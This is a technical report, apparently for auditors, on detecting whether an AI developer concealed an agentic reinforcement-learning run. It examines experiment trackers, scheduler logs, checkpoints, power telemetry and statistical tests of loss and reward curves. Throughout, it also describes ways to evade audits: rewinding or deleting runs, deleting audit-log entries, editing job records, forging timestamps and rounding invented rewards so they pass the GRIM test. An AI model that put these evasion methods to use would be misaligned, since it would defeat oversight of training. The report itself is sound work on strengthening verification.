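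Renaming metrics and settings also doesn't change how the machines work. An RL program has to generate responses, score them and send updated weights back to the software that generates the next batch. One of Hugging Face's example scripts assigns four machines to training and a fifth to generation. For an agent, generation also stops and starts. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* describes rollouts of up to 100 alternating model calls and commands. Telemetry may show this pattern, although running many rollouts at once will make it harder to see. Collecting transcripts for later fine-tuning produces the same alternation but sends no updated weights back to the model.

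The amount of compute a run used is a much weaker sign of reinforcement learning. According to Together AI, DeepSWE was trained on 64 GPUs for six days, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The runs in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) each allowed up to 80 tool calls per rollout and took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours on one machine with eight GPUs. The longest therefore lasted about 50 hours, and a large developer could easily overlook a run that small in its own accounts.

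## How experiment trackers allow records to be changed and deleted

A reward curve in a tracker is useful to an auditor only if nobody has changed it since the training script sent it. Trackers let researchers correct wrong settings, rename runs and delete failed experiments, all of which are part of normal work. An auditor therefore needs to know which changes a tracker allows, who can make them and what trace the changes leave.

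Weights & Biases (W&B) runs on its maker's shared servers ("Multi-tenant Cloud"), on a separate installation for one customer ("Dedicated Cloud") or on the customer's own machines ("Self-Managed"). MLflow is open-source software that a team can run itself. According to its *Backend Stores* page, MLflow keeps settings and metrics in a database, by default a single file named `mlflow.db` in the folder where someone started the program. TensorBoard, also open-source, draws curves from event files that the training script writes to a folder. Trackio is a newer tracker from Hugging Face, still in beta. According to Hugging Face's *Storage Schema and Direct Queries*, it keeps each project in its own database file, stored on the user's machine by default.

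| | W&B | MLflow | TensorBoard | Trackio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data lies | W&B's servers or the developer's | A database that the developer chooses | Event files in a folder | One database file per project, with an optional copy on a server |
| Who can change logged values | Users can replace summary values, but need the "rewind" feature to change a curve | Nobody through MLflow's own commands, which only add values | Anyone who can write to the folder | Anyone who can write to the database file |
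| Who can change settings | Users, even after the run ends | Nobody through MLflow's own commands | Anyone who can write to the folder | Anyone who can write to the database file |
| Who can change a run's name | Users, even after the run ends | Anyone who can reach the server or, with logins on, users with edit permission | Anyone who can rename the folder | Anyone who can write to the database file |
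| Who can delete a run | Its creator or a team administrator | Anyone who can reach the server or, with logins on, users with the "manage" permission | Anyone who can write to the folder | Anyone who can write to the database file |
| Whether they can undo it | For seven days, but not for deleted attachments | Until someone runs `mlflow gc` | Only from a backup | Only from a backup |
| What trace remains | An audit log on some plans, and a run ID that nobody can reuse | The deleted run itself, until someone runs `mlflow gc` | None in TensorBoard | Perhaps a gap in the row numbers |

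### Editing a finished run

W&B's *How do I update run config tags and notes* explains how to edit the settings, name, tags and notes of a finished run, and how to edit many runs with one script. A developer could use such a script to change the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 1 in the configuration of every run in a project, which would remove one sign of reinforcement learning.

Each run also has a summary, which by default holds the last value of each metric. W&B's *Log summary* says that users can add to it after the run ends, and that changing a summary value erases the previous one. The full curve remains, so an auditor can recompute the summary and compare. A mismatch may be innocent, because users can set the summary to show the best or average value instead of the last.

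Changing the curve itself takes more effort. W&B's *Rewind a run* describes a feature that cuts a run's history back to a chosen step and lets a script log new values from there under the same run ID. In W&B's example, a run logs a straight line for 300 steps. The user then rewinds it to step 200, repeats the straight line up to step 250 and logs a wavy line after that. The project page then shows a single run with a continuous curve. A developer could rewind an RL run to its first steps and log invented loss values and no reward values.

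Rewinding a run leaves more evidence than editing a setting. W&B archives the original run and links to it from a field called "Forked From", so an auditor should check that field on every run that matters. The rewound run also starts a new console log. The feature is in private preview and customers have to ask W&B support for access, so W&B should be able to say whether a developer had access.

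Users have ordinary reasons to want these features. On W&B's forum, in *Can you edit config of a run after it finishes?*, aceticia wanted to correct the config of runs whose script had ignored some settings, and W&B's staff replied with instructions. In *Delete part of logs*, dmytro-hover wanted to delete the part of a run where training had failed, because its extreme values made the plots useless for comparison. In *Overwrite previously logged metrics when resuming a run*, a user whose evaluation had broken down wanted to rerun it and fill in the missing scores. The Kempner Institute teaches its researchers to rewind a run when they need to correct its history. An edited record is therefore weak evidence of deceit unless the edit removed something relevant to the declaration.

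MLflow's own commands are stricter. *Log Batch*, a manual page from Databricks, the company that created MLflow, states that a new metric value never overwrites an old one and that trying to change a setting produces an error. A researcher who logs a corrected reward leaves both values in the record, so an auditor should ask for the full history of each metric. A new tag value, however, replaces the old one.

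The dates in MLflow are less reliable than the values. According to Databricks' *Log Metric*, the script that sends a metric also supplies its timestamp. Databricks' *Update* lists a run's end time, name and status as fields a user can change later. A developer could create a run today whose metrics are all dated last year.

These rules don't constrain someone who can open the database directly. Anyone with write access to `mlflow.db` can change any value in it with ordinary database software. Trackio's query command can only read data, but other programs can still write to its database file.

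The name on a run may not be the name of the person who ran it. W&B's *Team settings* explains that automated jobs can log runs through a service account, which belongs to no person, and can attribute each run to any team member by setting a username in advance. Trackio's tables have no column for a user. According to Hugging Face, a script that sends metrics to a self-hosted Trackio server identifies itself with the same token that the dashboard uses, so two people who share a token would look identical.

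### Deleting a run

On W&B, ordinary team members can delete only the runs they created, while team administrators can delete anything. W&B's *How can I recover deleted runs* says that users can restore a run within seven days of deleting it, and suggests uploading the logs again by hand after that. A record that an honest researcher re-uploads this way is hard to tell from a fabricated one, because in both cases a script sent the numbers to the tracker long after the training.

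Restoring a deleted run may not restore its checkpoints. When users delete a run, they can also choose to delete its artifacts, which are the files attached to it. W&B's *Delete runs* warns that this deletion is permanent, even if the run is later restored. An auditor could then recover the logged curves but have no weights to compare with them.

Some traces of a deleted run last longer than seven days. W&B never lets anyone reuse a deleted run's ID, and a script that tries to will fail with an error. If an auditor found an unfamiliar run ID in a job's output or a checkpoint's folder name, the developer could try to start a run with that ID while the auditor watched. An error would suggest that the run had existed, but wouldn't show what it contained. On Dedicated Cloud and Self-Managed installations, a setting controls how long the data of deleted runs stays in storage. Shortening that period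 can permanently destroy data, so an auditor should ask the developer at the outset not to change the setting.

MLflow hides a deleted run but keeps it. As a personal blog by claudia explains, deletion only changes a field in the database from "active" to "deleted", and users can reverse it. An auditor with access to the database can list every run marked "deleted". Running `mlflow gc` removes these runs permanently. According to Databricks' *Restore Run*, trying to restore a permanently deleted run produces the same error as trying to restore one that never existed.

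Trackio keeps even less of a record of changes, with no database table for edits or deletions. Hugging Face's *Python API for Managing Runs* describes a command that deletes a run and another that moves it to a different project, but none that restores a deleted run. One of the page's example scripts deletes every run older than a chosen date. The database numbers its rows, so deleting a run would probably leave a gap if later runs had already added rows. Deleting the newest run would leave no gap, because the next run would reuse its numbers.

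Trackio is also phasing out a storage option that might have preserved old versions. Users could save its data to a Hugging Face dataset, a Git repository that normally keeps earlier versions of each file. Hugging Face now advises them to use a "bucket" instead and plans to remove the dataset option. It says a bucket stores the database directly, "without git overhead".

People delete many runs because they are short of storage. In *Error attempting to undelete runs*, gaelleu had deleted runs because space was running out, then needed the graphs for a compulsory assignment and could not recover them.

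### The W&B audit log

W&B offers an audit log of what people do in the tracker. W&B's list of logged actions includes `run:update`, `run:delete`, `run:delete_many`, `run:undelete_many` and `project:delete`. An entry can include the time, the user's ID and email address, the IP address, the project and a response code, which normally shows whether the request succeeded.

W&B publishes every key that can appear in an entry in its log, and none holds a run ID or the old or new value of a setting. Suppose an engineer changes the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 1 on a finished run. The log could show that this engineer updated a run in this project at 14:05, but not which run, which setting or the earlier value of 8. Correcting a spelling mistake in the run's name could produce the same entry.

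The log is also a poor way to count missing runs. The list of actions has no `run:create`, so an auditor can't subtract the number of deleted runs from the number started. `run:delete_many` covers a whole batch, and no key gives the size of the batch. The log is more complete for artifacts, because it covers both their creation and deletion and can include a hash of the contents. A developer that uploads its checkpoints as artifacts could therefore leave a more exact record of the checkpoints than of the runs that produced them.

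Access to the log depends on how the developer uses W&B.

| Deployment | How the developer gets the log | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-tenant Cloud | On request from W&B's servers, with an Enterprise plan | At most seven days per request; no entries for open or public projects |
| Dedicated Cloud | On request; also as a copy every ten minutes if the customer provides its own storage | The copies omit email addresses and the names of projects and teams |
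| Self-Managed | On request, and as a copy every ten minutes | The same omissions; the developer runs the server and the storage |

Only the developer's administrators can fetch the log, so an auditor receives it from the organisation under investigation. On Dedicated Cloud and Self-Managed installations, the administrator can also request a version without personal information, which omits project names. The auditor should ask for the full version and watch the administrator download it.

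W&B advises developers that must keep the log for a set period to move it regularly to long-term storage. An auditor who examines a run a year later may be able to see the log only if the developer did so.

### One administrator for the record and its log

On W&B's own cloud, the developer's staff can delete runs, but W&B operates the server that writes the audit log. If the developer hosts the tracker itself, its own administrators control the server, the database and the storage that holds the copied log. Unless that storage prevents changes, an administrator could delete a run and then delete the log entry about it. Administrators can also edit scheduler databases, although a different team may manage those.

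MLflow requires no login unless the administrator turns logins on. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, the administrator can turn them off again at any time by restarting the server without one option, and restarting it with the option restores the old users and permissions. While logins are off, anyone who can reach the server could change a run without giving a name. The first administrator account also comes with a published password, which MLflow's documentation recommends changing promptly.

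MLflow's permissions can at least limit what researchers change or delete. When logins are turned on, a user needs the "edit" permission to log metrics and the higher "manage" permission to delete a run. The edit permission also lets users rename old runs, so a researcher who can add to the record can also change parts of it. Whoever creates an experiment (MLflow's name for a group of runs) automatically gets the manage permission for it.

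MLflow 3.17 added separate permissions for the runs inside an experiment. According to *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* in MLflow's documentation, a permission on runs takes precedence over the permission on the experiment. A developer could therefore let researchers log and edit runs but not delete them, even in experiments the researchers created, although the researchers could still delete those experiments entirely. Server administrators bypass all these permission checks.

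### Neptune's closure and OpenAI's missing entries

Records can also disappear when a service closes. Neptune was an experiment tracker that customers could use on Neptune's servers or install on their own. On 3 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to acquire the company. Neptune (2025) gave customers of the hosted service about three months to move their data and provided an export tool and guides to other trackers. It also promised not to transfer customers' content to OpenAI. Neptune made separate arrangements for customers with their own installations.

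Neptune's hosted service closed on 6 March 2026. According to its *Service shutdown overview*, Neptune then deleted all the data it still held, and nobody can recover it.

A developer that used Neptune's hosted service before it closed may now have only an export, or files it saved locally during training. The developer could have edited either, and Neptune no longer holds the originals to check them against. If the developer loaded the export into another tracker, that tracker may show the runs as newer than they are. An auditor should ask when the developer made the export and whether anyone outside the company received a hash of it at the time. Some developers will have lost genuine records because they missed the export deadline, but others could falsely blame the closure for a gap. An old invoice would prove only that the developer had an account.

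A log can also fail while the service that writes it keeps running. OpenAI lost entries from its API Platform's audit logs, which let business customers see who changed their accounts, for example by creating an access key or removing a user. These logs did not record how OpenAI trained its own models.

OpenAI traced the loss to an accident in November 2025. It had split a large internal service into smaller ones and left a necessary setting out of one of them, which then stopped publishing audit entries. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of entries. It found the problem on 19 February 2026 after a customer reported it, and fixed it the same day.

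OpenAI could rebuild only some of the missing entries from other data. The rebuilt entries don't show who made each change, because OpenAI had stored that information nowhere else. For several kinds of change, OpenAI could reconstruct only the latest update to each item. An auditor examining a training record would particularly want to know who made each change and what the earlier updates were. OpenAI suggested that affected customers check their own records, and it now monitors the number of entries of each type. A developer could monitor its tracker's audit log in the same way, to find out within days if entries suddenly stopped being recorded.

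### Write-once storage and separate administrators

Files in write-once storage cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. According to W&B's manual, customers subject to HIPAA, the American law on health records, must keep audit logs under similar protection for at least six years, so that nobody inside or outside the organisation can alter or delete them. Those who use Dedicated Cloud with their own storage must set up this protection themselves.

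If the W&B audit log is copied to write-once storage every ten minutes, an administrator who deletes a run can't erase the log's record of the deletion after the next copy. Each run's metrics and settings need the same protection because the audit log doesn't contain them. A developer could export them to write-once storage every night, and an auditor could then compare the tracker with the nightly copies and see, for example, that a setting was 8 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. This comparison would miss changes made before the first copy, invented numbers, and any run with the tracker switched off.

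The protection is harder to undo when different people administer the tracker and the storage. If neither has rights over the other's system, deleting a record unnoticed requires both of them. W&B recommends that each team have more than one administrator so that work can continue when one is away, but this doesn't provide that separation because each of them can delete any run. Separation also helps little if both people work for a developer that wants the record gone. Hash-chained logs and hashes sent to outsiders during the run address that case.

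These protections make work less convenient for researchers. With write-once storage, aceticia would have had to leave the wrong settings in place and add a dated correction beside them, and every later script would have to select the right version. The failed section of dmytro-hover's curve would remain too, though the tracker could hide it from plots. A password or private document that someone logged by mistake would stay until the retention date. If only a separate administrator can delete runs, researchers have to wait for that person whenever they want to tidy a project.

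Metrics, settings and audit entries take up little storage, so a developer can lock all of them for years. Checkpoints take up far more. A reasonable compromise would be to lock the small records and a hash of every checkpoint, but let researchers delete the checkpoints on a published schedule. The auditor would lose the deleted weights but would still know that they had existed, and could check any surviving copy against its hash.

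## Comparing experiment logs, scheduler records and checkpoints

Write-once storage preserves whatever the developer puts in it, including invented numbers. An auditor can check whether a tracker entry describes training that took place by comparing it with the scheduler's job record and the checkpoints the run should have produced. Each record covers a different part of the run, so someone who invents a loss curve must also account for the machines and hours the run would have used and the weights it would have produced.

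Comparing the records is most useful when different people control them. Suppose a forger has a one-in-two chance of getting a false tracker entry past an auditor, and the same chance with a false job record. If the forger has to falsify them separately, the chance of succeeding with both is one in four. If one administrator can rewrite both to match, the chance stays close to one in two. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that every verification tool is imperfect, so verifiers will often need to combine tools that make up for each other's weaknesses.

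Shavit's monitoring scheme relies on a comparison of this kind. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips, and the developer would have to supply a training transcript for every snapshot of weights logged on them. A secret run would leave snapshots that match no transcript. Many existing chips lack the security features the scheme requires, so for now an auditor has to start with the scheduler's records.

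### What Slurm and Kubernetes keep

The *sacct* manual page from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, lists more than a hundred fields that a job record can contain. They include the user, the command that launched the job, the working folder, the machines, and the times when the job entered the queue, started and ended.

A job's record may not include the number of GPUs, because Slurm doesn't track GPUs by default, according to SchedMD's *sacctmgr*. The auditor may then have to work out the number from the list of machines. Slurm also stores a job's script and environment variables only if an administrator has turned that on. A recent version lets administrators purge these separately, according to SchedMD's mailing-list message *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*. An old job's record may therefore still include its times but not the script that would show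 which training program it ran.

Users can edit the comment on their own finished jobs, and administrators can change more. A SchedMD documentation page describes a command that changes the resources listed for a finished job and permanently overwrites the original value. But the same page's list of fields that can change after a job ends doesn't include resources, so an auditor should ask the AI developer to try the command on a test job. If it works, an administrator could make the record of a 256-GPU job show eight GPUs. The command doesn't change the list of machines, so the record might then show 32 machines but only eight GPUs in total.

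Anyone with the password for the accounting service's database user can avoid these limits. Slurm's setup instructions give that user full rights over the accounting data, including the right to edit or delete any row. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* describes an `AuditRPCs` option that logs the address, user and type of every request to the accounting service. This log would record changes made with Slurm's own commands but not changes made directly in the database.

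Slurm does not purge job records unless an administrator sets a purge period, which can be in months, days or hours. The deletion is permanent unless archiving is also on. *SlurmDB Archive settings?* (Edmon, 2022) gives the settings of a Harvard cluster that archives job records and purges them from the database after six months. The cluster purges usage totals on the same schedule, so an auditor examining a job more than six months old would depend on the archive files and would need to know who had access to them.

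Job records can also be missing even if nobody purged them. A setting named `nojobs` stops Slurm from storing them, and Slurm drops records if the accounting service is down for too long. In *not enough job data stored in slurm database*, Huang (2023) found no records of jobs from January to March 2022 and believed that Slurm had never stored them.

Many developers run training jobs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. By default, it keeps less history than Slurm. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes a setting that deletes a job's entry a chosen number of seconds after the job ends. Kubernetes also issues short notices, called events, when something happens to a container. The StarlingX bug report *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased* says that events expire after one hour by default and that this is too short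 for debugging.

The Kubernetes audit log is more useful. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, it can show who did what, when and from where, but the cluster's audit policy determines what it records. If the policy covers full requests, the log can include each job's container image, command and number of GPUs. Administrators also decide how long to keep the log. STIG Viewer's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set* (2025) reproduces a security rule that flags any cluster whose retention period is unset or shorter than 30 days. A cluster that deletes its logs after 30 days could therefore comply, but most of a year's records would be gone by the time of an annual audit.

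### Joining the records

An auditor needs shared details to establish that a job record, a tracker entry and a checkpoint belong to the same run.

| Detail | Slurm | Tracker | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job number | `JobID` and `SLUID` | Only if the training script logs it | Sometimes in the folder name |
| Machines | `NodeList` | Host name, if the tracker collects it | Usually none |
| Time | `Submit`, `Start` and `End` | Time of each logged value | File times |
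| Training steps | None | Step number of each logged value | Step number and optimizer's state |
| Location | `WorkDir` and `SubmitLine` | Output folder in the configuration | Path to the file |
| Person | `User` | Username | Owner of the file |

The job number is the best way to link the three kinds of record. A training script can copy it into the tracker and the checkpoint with a line or two of code, so a record-keeping rule could require this while adding almost no work. Without the job number, the auditor has to match the records by machine and time, which is difficult if several runs shared the machines.

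`JobID` doesn't always identify a single run. If a job crashes and Slurm puts it back in the queue, the job keeps its `JobID` but gets a new `SLUID`, an identifier that is unique across the whole accounting system. Readers can also confuse Slurm's job steps with training steps. A job step is a command launched within a job. Slurm doesn't count training steps, which are individual updates to the model's weights.

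### Missing numbers and mismatched times

The simplest test is to look for gaps in the job numbers. Slurm normally numbers jobs in sequence across all users of a cluster, so the auditor can list every number in a period and ask about any that are missing. The auditor should also ask for an experiment tracker entry for every large job, in case someone trained a model with the tracker switched off.

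An engineer who exports the job list with default settings can accidentally leave out jobs. By default, `sacct` covers only the current cluster, only jobs since midnight and, for ordinary users, only their own jobs. It also omits the earlier runs of a job that Slurm requeued. The auditor should specify the exact command, with `--allusers`, `--allclusters`, `--duplicates` and a start date, and watch an administrator run it.

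Job numbers also start again from 1 after they reach a maximum. *New (and recurring) Jobid reuse behavior* (rl303f, 2018) describes a cluster that had passed its maximum of 67,043,328. Each time someone restarted Slurm, the cluster began to reuse old numbers in the 60 millions, filling gaps apparently at random. An auditor could easily mistake this for tampering. In SchedMD's *JobId issue after MaxJobId has been reached*, a support engineer explains that the database keeps jobs with the same number as separate entries, which the auditor can tell apart by their submission times.

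The next test compares how long the log and the job lasted. A job normally lasts longer than its log, because the program has to load the model before the first step and save it after the last. The auditor should add up the durations of all the jobs that contributed to the run and subtract any time Slurm lists as suspended. If the log continues after the last job ended, the developer may have left out another job, or a script may have generated fake numbers on a different machine. If the timestamps differ by a whole number of hours, the cause is probably a time-zone error, since `sacct` prints times without a zone and trackers often use universal time.

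A checkpoint from step 2,000 should have a file time shortly after the tracker's entry for that step. File times are weak evidence because copying a file can reset them and anyone with write access can change them. The optimizer's state is more useful. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, it normally includes a count of the updates so far, which a forger could edit but might not think to. If a checkpoint labelled "step 2,000" has a count of 9,400, the model has probably had more training than the label indicates, although a run that resumed from an older optimizer state would show the same mismatch.

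### Recomputing the loss

Auditors can check a loss curve against saved checkpoints. The loss logged at step 2,001 is the error of the model after step 2,000, measured on the batch of data for step 2,001. An auditor with the step 2,000 checkpoint and that batch can therefore recalculate the loss and compare it with the log.

The auditor has to calculate the loss the same way the training program did. Fine-tuning programs often calculate it only on the answers, not the prompts, and some log the average over several steps. Small hardware differences will also change the last few digits. To separate these effects from a real mismatch, the auditor can test the same checkpoint on the next ten or twenty batches. Some batches are harder than others, and the weights change little over a few steps of fine-tuning, so the recomputed losses should rise and fall with the logged ones. They probably won't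 if the log came from a different run or a random number generator.

The test takes little computing. For a model with 70 billion parameters and batches of 500,000 tokens, one batch takes the equivalent of about three minutes on one H100, a GPU common in AI training, although the model's weights are too large to fit on a single H100. A full 10,000-step run would take 30,000 times as much computing.

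A match shows that the log, the batch and the checkpoint are consistent with each other, but not that training on that data produced the weights. A developer could take checkpoints from an RL run, calculate their losses on an innocuous dataset and enter those losses in a false log. The auditor would have to re-run some training steps to find out whether training on the declared data turns one checkpoint into the next. This is possible only if the developer has kept the data in its original order, which for an RL run means keeping the rollouts.

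### Power and network readings

Telemetry can show whether the machines' activity matches the log. Slurm can record the energy a job consumed, but SchedMD warns that the figure is accurate only if no other jobs shared its machines, which is usually the case for large training jobs. Power is a better guide to GPU activity than the usual "utilisation" reading, which can count a GPU as busy even if its program is only waiting for another machine.

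In supervised fine-tuning, the machines exchange updates at regular intervals and have little reason to contact anything except storage and the tracker. Agentic RL adds traffic to the sandboxes and, if separate machines generate the rollouts, regular transfers of new weights to those machines. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each transfer is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Supervised fine-tuning would not easily explain repeated transfers of that size to machines that send no gradients back. These weight transfers may not appear if the same machines do both the training and the generation.

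The developer usually runs the monitoring software and can edit or delete what it collects. Readings signed by the chip would be harder to falsify. Even with genuine readings, a developer could run pointless calculations to make a fictitious training run look real.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer declares that it fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens in 10,000 steps. The job record lists 32 machines with eight H100 GPUs each, for a total of 256 GPUs, and an elapsed time of 72 hours.

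Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to change its weights. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is:

C = 6ND = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁹) = 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision common in training. If the program achieves 40% of this, the run needs about 1,475 GPU-hours, or 5.8 hours on 256 GPUs. The job ran on 256 GPUs for 72 hours, using 18,432 GPU-hours, which is 12.5 times as much. The surplus of about 17,000 GPU-hours is almost twice what DeepSWE's RL training took.

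The assumed 40% could be wrong, but the actual figure would have to be 3.2% to account for the whole difference. The table lists other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Innocent or damaging | Record that would help to separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Slow storage or a faulty network delayed every step | Innocent | Tracker times about 26 seconds apart instead of 2; checkpoints spread over all 72 hours |
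| Training ended after six hours and nobody released the machines | Innocent | Power readings close to idle for the other 66 hours |
| The run crashed and started again several times | Innocent | Console output; repeated step numbers; earlier runs of the job in Slurm |
| Engineers tried other settings or tested the model in the same job | Innocent | Tracker entries and saved results for each trial or test |
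| The developer trained on more data than it declared | Damaging | Update count in the optimizer's state; data read from storage; steady training power for 72 hours |
| The job also generated agent rollouts for later fine-tuning | Damaging | Sandbox logs; saved transcripts; long periods of text generation |
| The job also ran agentic RL | Damaging | Sandbox logs; alternating generation and training; transfers of new weights |

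Energy readings are a good first check on the claim that someone forgot to release the machines. Suppose a busy H100 draws 700 watts and an idle one draws 100. All 256 would consume about 46 gigajoules if they ran at full power for 72 hours, but about 10 if they trained for 5.8 hours and then sat idle for the rest of that time. A reading close to 10, after subtracting what each machine's other parts consumed, would support the claim.

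A reading of 25 would be ambiguous, because GPUs draw less than full power while they wait for data, and many also do while they generate text. More frequent readings might distinguish the two cases, since slow training would repeat the same pattern about every 26 seconds, while agent rollouts can last many minutes and vary in length.

A developer hiding RL could enter false timestamps 26 seconds apart in the experiment tracker to make the fine-tuning look slow. The auditor could then ask the developer to run a hundred steps of the declared training on the same machines. If they took about three and a half minutes, as they would at normal speed, the developer would have to show what had slowed the original run, perhaps with a repair ticket for the network.

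Trial runs are the hardest innocent explanation to check. Engineers test several settings before they choose one, and they may not log every attempt. A developer that says it used 17,000 GPU-hours on unrecorded trials may be telling the truth, but it can't prove this from these records, so the auditor should leave those hours in the unexplained total.

### In-house and rented clusters

The example assumes that the job record is genuine. On a developer's own cluster, the scheduler's administrators usually work for the same company as the people who train the models. An administrator could edit the record to show a six-hour job and delete the telemetry for the other 66 hours. On a rented cluster, some of the records belong to the cloud provider.

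| Record | In-house cluster | Rented cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Job record | Developer | Usually the developer; the provider if it runs the scheduler |
| Times when machines started and stopped | Developer | Provider |
| Power readings for each machine | Developer | Provider, if it collects them |
| Bill | Electricity company, for the whole site | Provider, often for each machine |

If the developer rented the 32 machines by the hour, the provider's invoice would show about 18,432 GPU-hours. A job record edited to show a six-hour run would account for only 1,536. Slurm can also store the identifier, type, start time and end time of each cloud machine, so the auditor can match a job to individual lines in the provider's records. The auditor should get the invoice from the provider, because the developer could alter its own copy.

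Invoices are less informative for reserved machines, because a developer that has reserved 256 GPUs for a year may pay the same whether they train, generate rollouts or sit idle. The provider could then help only if it had kept machine-level readings, which it may not have done. It also normally sees which machines a customer used but not what ran on them. A developer could use a second provider for RL and direct the auditor only to the first, though payments in the developer's accounts might reveal the second.

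A provider may not be fully independent either. It may own part of the developer or depend on it for much of its income, and a state could order both to produce matching records. Even so, falsifying an invoice involves another company's staff, systems and accounts.

Fewer outsiders hold records of what runs on an in-house cluster. The electricity company measures only the whole site's use. 256 H100s at full power draw about 180 kilowatts, which is less than 0.2% of the total at a 100-megawatt site and too little to notice among ordinary variations. A developer with its own cluster can partly make up for this by giving a separate team control of the scheduler's database or sending daily copies of the job records to an outsider. Slurm can also write basic job details to a separate text file, which would help an auditor if someone else controlled it, though Slurm's guide calls the file "probably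 redundant" alongside the database.

### False alarms

How often honestly kept records disagree depends on the cluster and its users' habits, so a figure from one developer may not apply to another. The published curves for the coding-agent run in *FC-SWE* joined four segments over only 84 steps.

A crash affects several records. If a run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and crashes at step 1,430, it resumes from step 1,000, so the log may contain steps 1,001 to 1,430 twice, with slightly different losses. The job time includes the lost work, but the final step count doesn't. If Slurm requeues the job, it also resets the submission time. The auditor can look for the failed machine's name in the job record and for a matching entry in Slurm's list of machines that went down.

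Administrative problems can also cause false alarms. Slurm's "fix" for jobs with no recorded end can make a log appear to run far longer than its job. A wrong clock on one machine can make a checkpoint appear older than the step that produced it. The clock error should affect every file the machine wrote that day, so the auditor can check unrelated files for the same offset.

These errors can overwhelm an investigation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer runs 20,000 jobs in a year, one job hides agentic RL, and 3% of the honestly recorded jobs have a mismatch. Even tests that never missed a hidden run would flag about 600 honestly recorded jobs along with the one hiding agentic RL.

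Checking only jobs above 1,000 GPU-hours would cut the number of alarms, but a developer could split a secret run into smaller jobs. Some of the coding-agent runs described earlier took less than 200 GPU-hours in total and would fall below that limit without any splitting. A better approach is to add up the unexplained GPU-hours for each project and investigate the largest totals first. Twenty small mismatches in one team's jobs may just come from unreliable code, but together they could also account for an entire RL run.

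## Statistical tests for fabricated loss and reward curves

An auditor who has a curve but no checkpoints or job record to compare it with may still be able to detect a forgery from the numbers. The noise in a real curve depends on the run's settings, and someone who invents a curve has to invent the noise too.

A developer hiding agentic RL must fabricate a loss curve if it claims to have done fine-tuning instead, or a reward curve if it claims to have run RL only on single answers to maths problems. A false reward curve is easier to recognise, because rewards of 0 or 1 follow simple arithmetic that an auditor can check, while losses can take any value.

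### What makes a genuine curve rough

The loss logged at each step is an average over a batch of examples, and some batches are harder than others. If the losses of individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each batch holds 64 examples, the logged loss will scatter around its trend by about 0.4/√64 = 0.05. A batch four times as large would halve the scatter.

The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, also affects the curve. A high rate makes the weights jitter, which keeps the loss higher than it could be. Most training programs lower the rate towards the end, which reduces the jitter and makes the loss drop. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a simple mathematical model of this jitter that accurately predicted loss curves for several learning-rate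 schedules. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found no final drop in models trained at a constant rate. If a configuration file gives a constant rate but the pretraining loss falls steeply at the end, the developer should explain why.

Faults and restarts can also leave marks on a loss curve. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, the loss rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparing the curve with a smaller model's showed that the trouble had begun at about 60%, when the job restarted on a new allocation of machines. The cause was a numerical error that occurred only when the program divided its batches in certain ways. A forger would be unlikely to invent such a fault. But many restarts do no damage, so a smooth curve across several restarts is not suspicious by itself.

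### Impossible averages

Suppose a step has 1,024 rollouts, as in the single-turn stage of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, and each scores 0 or 1. The mean reward must then be a multiple of 1/1024. To four decimal places, 422 successes give 0.4121 and 423 give 0.4131, so a logged mean of 0.4125 is impossible.

This is the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed in 2016 to find errors in psychology papers. Of the 260 articles they examined, 71 reported enough detail for the test, and 36 of those contained at least one impossible mean. Brown and two other researchers later used the test on papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about a pizza buffet. Many of the means were impossible, and in many cases the papers had misstated the sample size.

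The test needs at least four decimal places. The possible means are slightly less than 0.001 apart, so every value with three decimal places passes. With four, about one arbitrary value in ten passes, so twenty invented values would almost never all pass. The auditor should therefore export the stored numbers instead of reading them off a chart.

In RL, too, a wrong sample size is the most likely innocent explanation for a failed test. DeepSWE's training program excluded rollouts that ran out of time or steps, and if a program also leaves such rollouts out of the logged mean, the denominator changes from step to step. If the program logs an average over ten steps, the values are multiples of 1/10,240. The test is useless when rewards include partial credit or a penalty for long answers, or when a reward model gives fractional scores, so it would seldom apply to RL from human feedback.

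Anyone who knows about the test can pass it by rounding each invented value to the nearest multiple of 1/1024, which takes one line of code.

### Curves that are too smooth or too rough

The auditor can also check whether the curve has the right amount of noise. If each of N rollouts succeeds independently with probability p, the standard deviation of their mean is:

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For a success rate of p = 0.4 and N = 1,024 rollouts per step, the measured success rate should have a standard deviation of √(0.24/1024), or about 0.015. The true success rate changes little between neighbouring steps (even a climb of 0.35 over 250 steps averages only 0.0014 a step), so the differences between neighbouring values should be mostly sampling noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.022 (0.015 × √2). If an auditor finds a standard deviation of 0.002 instead, the curve is much too smooth for independent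 rollouts.

The noise should also change as the model improves. It is about 0.016 when half the rollouts succeed but 0.004 when 2% do. A forger who adds the same amount of noise throughout will make the start of the curve too rough or the middle too smooth.

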